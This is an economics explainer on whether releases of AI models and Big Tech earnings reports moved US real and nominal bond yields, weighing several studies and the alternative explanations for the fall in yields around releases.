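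Investors might react to AI news later, when the Fed next explains its view of the economy. Before 2020, most of the fall in long-term yields came in the three-day windows around Fed meetings, which suggests that investors used the meetings to update their views about the distant future. Since 2020, however, the natural rate has risen despite falling around Fed meetings, so the rise came on other days. Christensen and Rudebusch call this recent rise a puzzle.

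The ten-year Treasury yield fell by a total of 99 basis points over the 75 days in the windows around AI releases, but the fall is uncertain because the margin of error is about 105 basis points in either direction. The four estimates of the natural rate all rely on TIPS prices, so they provide less confirmation than four independent estimates would.

Even a three-day window can include other news. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The ten-year yield fell by about 20 basis points between March 10 and March 15 as investors rushed into Treasuries, which had little to do with GPT-4. That drop equals a fifth of the total decline for all 26 releases. But Christensen and Rudebusch report that the declines in the natural rate are spread fairly evenly across releases, so this episode can't explain all of them.

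### What happens when technology firms report their earnings

A new model shows investors what AI can do but not whether anyone will make money from it. Company earnings are better evidence of that. Cesa-Bianchi presents work by Ostry, Vicquéry and Zaratiegui on the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies. They measure the news in each earnings report by the change in the company's share price around the announcement. This improves on studies of model releases because the price change shows both whether the news was good and how much investors learned.

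Ostry and his co-authors find that American share prices, the dollar and inflation all rose after good earnings news, while the long-term real yield stayed broadly flat. They track inflation over a few days and in basis points, so they must mean investors' expected inflation. Nominal yields should then have risen by about as much as expected inflation.

Cesa-Bianchi thinks this fits a temporary burst of productivity growth. In that case, people spend the gains early, as some Fed officials fear, but growth doesn't stay high long enough to raise long-term real yields.

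Flat real yields have other possible explanations. Good earnings may mean that a few companies have more market power, which would raise their share prices without making the economy grow faster. Stronger demand for capital and higher saving by shareholders could also cancel out. Much of what these companies earn comes from phones, cars and advertising, so their results aren't purely news about AI. The Bank of England's *Daniel's Bank Underground blog posts*, a list of Daniel Ostry's articles for the Bank's staff blog, includes one from August 2026 on the opposite case, *If AI disappoints?*

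### Did real rates or expected inflation move?

If investors thought AI would mainly make things cheaper, nominal yields would fall around good news while TIPS yields stayed the same or rose. Breakeven inflation would shrink. The studies of model releases don't show this consistently:

| | Nominal yield | TIPS yield | Breakeven inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and Rudebusch, ten-year, total for 26 releases | −99 | −97 | −2 |
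| Björkegren, 30-year, average closed release | −13 to −18 | −7 to −10 | about −6 to −8 |
| Björkegren, 30-year, average open release | +11 to +15 | +7 to +9 | about +4 to +6 |

(All changes are in basis points. The last column is the difference between the other two.)

Real yields accounted for almost all of the fall in the three-day windows and a little over half of it in Björkegren's longer windows. Andrews and Farboodi's results are mixed. Around releases with good news, breakeven inflation rose slightly at short maturities and fell at long ones, but only the fall at the longest maturities was even marginally significant. Breakeven inflation fell more consistently around releases with bad news, the opposite of what one would expect if investors thought better AI meant lower inflation.

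Christensen and Rudebusch suggest that investors may have lowered their forecasts of real rates because they share Warsh's earlier view that AI is disinflationary. But that view should affect breakeven inflation first, and a few years of low inflation would not lower the real rate investors expect five to ten years ahead.

Only part of the fall in real yields came from lower expected short rates. The real yield for the period from five to ten years ahead fell by a total of 63 basis points in the three-day windows, while the four estimates of the natural rate for the same period fell by 23 to 35 basis points. The remaining half or so of the fall in the yield came from lower premiums.

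Real yields also fell at least as much at short maturities as at long ones. The average real yield over a ten-year horizon fell by 97 basis points. The implied fall was about 130 basis points for the first five years, twice as much as for the next five. In Andrews and Farboodi's sample, too, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around good news. A technology that will transform the economy in the 2030s should mostly affect distant rates. A larger fall in near-term rates looks more like a response to ordinary economic news, such as signs of a weaker economy or an imminent Fed rate cut.

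### Explanations for the fall

Several theories could explain why real yields fall when AI improves. Each also predicts something else that we can check:

| Explanation | What else should happen around releases |
|---|---|
| Investors expect slower growth | Share prices fall |
| They see less risk of extinction, or less chance of boundless plenty | Nominal and TIPS yields of the same maturity fall equally |
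| They are less certain how fast the economy will grow | Rates for the distant future fall more than nearer ones |
| They expect the gains to go to a few people | Share prices rise while safe yields fall |
| They think the government's debt has become safer | Insurance against a US default gets cheaper, and Treasury yields fall more than company bond yields |
| Other news happened to lower yields | A few episodes account for much of the fall |

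Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if θ is 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points, enough to reduce a growth forecast of 2% to 0.5%. This total is too large because it counts many days more than once. Thirty windows of 61 trading days contain 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 800. It is also hard to believe that investors became this gloomy while the share prices of AI companies soared. A smaller loss of confidence is possible, but share prices don't support it, since the S&P 500 and the chipmaker Nvidia did about as well around releases as on random dates.

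Yields would fall if investors came to think AI was less likely to cause either human extinction or unlimited plenty. For this to explain the data, their estimate of the yearly probability of such an outcome would have to fall by about 0.1 percentage points per release, or 2.9 points in total. The estimate would therefore have to start at 2.9% or more, which amounts to a chance of at least about 60% over thirty years. The 30-year real yield was below 2% in late 2022, too low for investors to have held such a belief. Allowing for double counting makes the numbers less implausible, but investors would still have to decide that extreme outcomes were less likely just as AI improved faster than they expected.

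A change in the probability of an extreme outcome should affect ordinary Treasuries and TIPS equally, because both would become worthless to their owners in the same futures. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, the price of long-term Treasuries rose relative to TIPS, which is weak evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, since the difference was only marginally significant and almost disappeared in the three-day windows. A better reason for doubt is that the explanation requires an implausibly large change in the probability people assign to such outcomes.

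**Greater uncertainty** about trend growth should lower the most distant rates the most. But in Andrews and Farboodi's data, the rates for each year from ten to twenty years ahead fell by about the same amount, roughly a tenth of a percentage point per release. Uncertainty may still have increased. Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, describes an index based on newspaper articles that link AI with economic uncertainty. The index rose when OpenAI released GPT-4 and again when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But R1 is an open-weight model, and yields have tended to rise around releases of such models. If uncertainty rises around both open-weight and closed releases, it can't explain why yields move in opposite directions.

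**Unequal gains.** If AI makes shareholders richer and threatens other people's wages, both groups may buy more safe bonds, as in the models of Caballero and Maresca. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that job losses, or gains that go mainly to entrepreneurs, could explain the results, but that she had no specific evidence for either. Björkegren's results provide some evidence. He finds that only closed releases lower yields, which this theory can explain because closed models let a few companies keep most of the profits, while open ones let other firms share in them. He also finds signs that big technology companies' shares did worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, though the estimates are imprecise. The main difficulty for the theory is that share prices did not clearly rise around closed releases, although shares are so volatile that a rise of 1% or 2% would be hard to detect.

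Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that good news about AI made Treasuries safer. The fall in premiums is the only result that clearly favours this theory, and other theories can also account for it. If Treasuries had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but its price changed little around releases. If only Treasuries had become safer, the gap between company bond yields and Treasury yields should have widened. Instead, both yields fell, and the gap narrowed slightly around good news. These tests are imperfect because AI could make companies safer too, and because investors may worry more about inflation eroding the debt than about default. But less fear of inflation should lower nominal yields more than TIPS yields, and in the three-day windows the two fell equally.

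**Other news.** Nine of the 30 model releases came during two large falls in bond yields. Three came between mid-October and late December 2023, when the ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 5% to 3.8% as inflation eased and the Fed signalled rate cuts. The other six came between mid-January and early April 2025, when the yield fell from 4.8% to 4.0%, largely because investors feared that tariffs would damage the economy.

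Andrews and Farboodi tried to rule out such coincidences. They added controls for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news, and the fall in yields around good news remained statistically significant at longer maturities. They also dropped up to three releases at a time. Yields still fell in every case, though the fall was no longer significant for some combinations. But removing both episodes would mean dropping nine releases. Yields also fell around good news in 2024, which neither episode affects, but that year had only three such releases.

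The date used for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is also open to question. Andrews and Farboodi list the model under January 30, 2025, early in the second episode, but Christensen and Rudebusch move it to December 11, 2024, when Google first made it available. The ten-year yield rose by about half a percentage point in the month after the December date.

Coincidence can explain why yields began to fall weeks before the releases and why near-term rates fell so much. It explains less well the link to the Metaculus forecasts and the result of the test that shifts yields through time, which allows for clusters of releases and still gives a p-value of 0.03 for good news. The most likely explanation is probably that closed models lowered real yields a little, perhaps because investors expect the gains to be unequal, and that two bond rallies made the effect look larger than it was.

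### News that these studies miss

The three-day windows cover only about a tenth of the trading days between November 2022 and September 2025. On the other days, investors also learned about AI from test results, leaks, spending plans and reports of how companies were using it. AI could therefore have raised real yields overall even if model releases lowered them. Suppose a company's plan to spend an extra $50 billion on data centers raises yields by 2 basis points, and releasing the model it trains there lowers them by 1. Yields would end up 1 basis point higher, but a study of releases would find only the fall.

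Longer windows, by contrast, leave few days for comparison, because by 2025 labs were releasing major models so often that most days were close to a release. This makes it hard to distinguish an effect of releases from a general trend in yields.

Model releases are also weak evidence about productivity. A new model may solve harder mathematical problems than the last one but do little for the average firm at first. Investors could think AI is advancing quickly but that its economic benefits are a decade away. Yields may respond more when official statistics or company accounts show that output per worker has risen, as they did in the late 1990s.

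Christensen and Rudebusch's sample ends in September 2025, and Andrews and Farboodi's ends in December 2025. Since May 2026, the ten-year TIPS yield has risen by several times the average fall around a model release in either study. If releases were still lowering real yields in 2026, something else was raising them by much more. The 2026 releases are a good test of whether yields fall around releases, because economists had chosen their windows and methods before those models came out.
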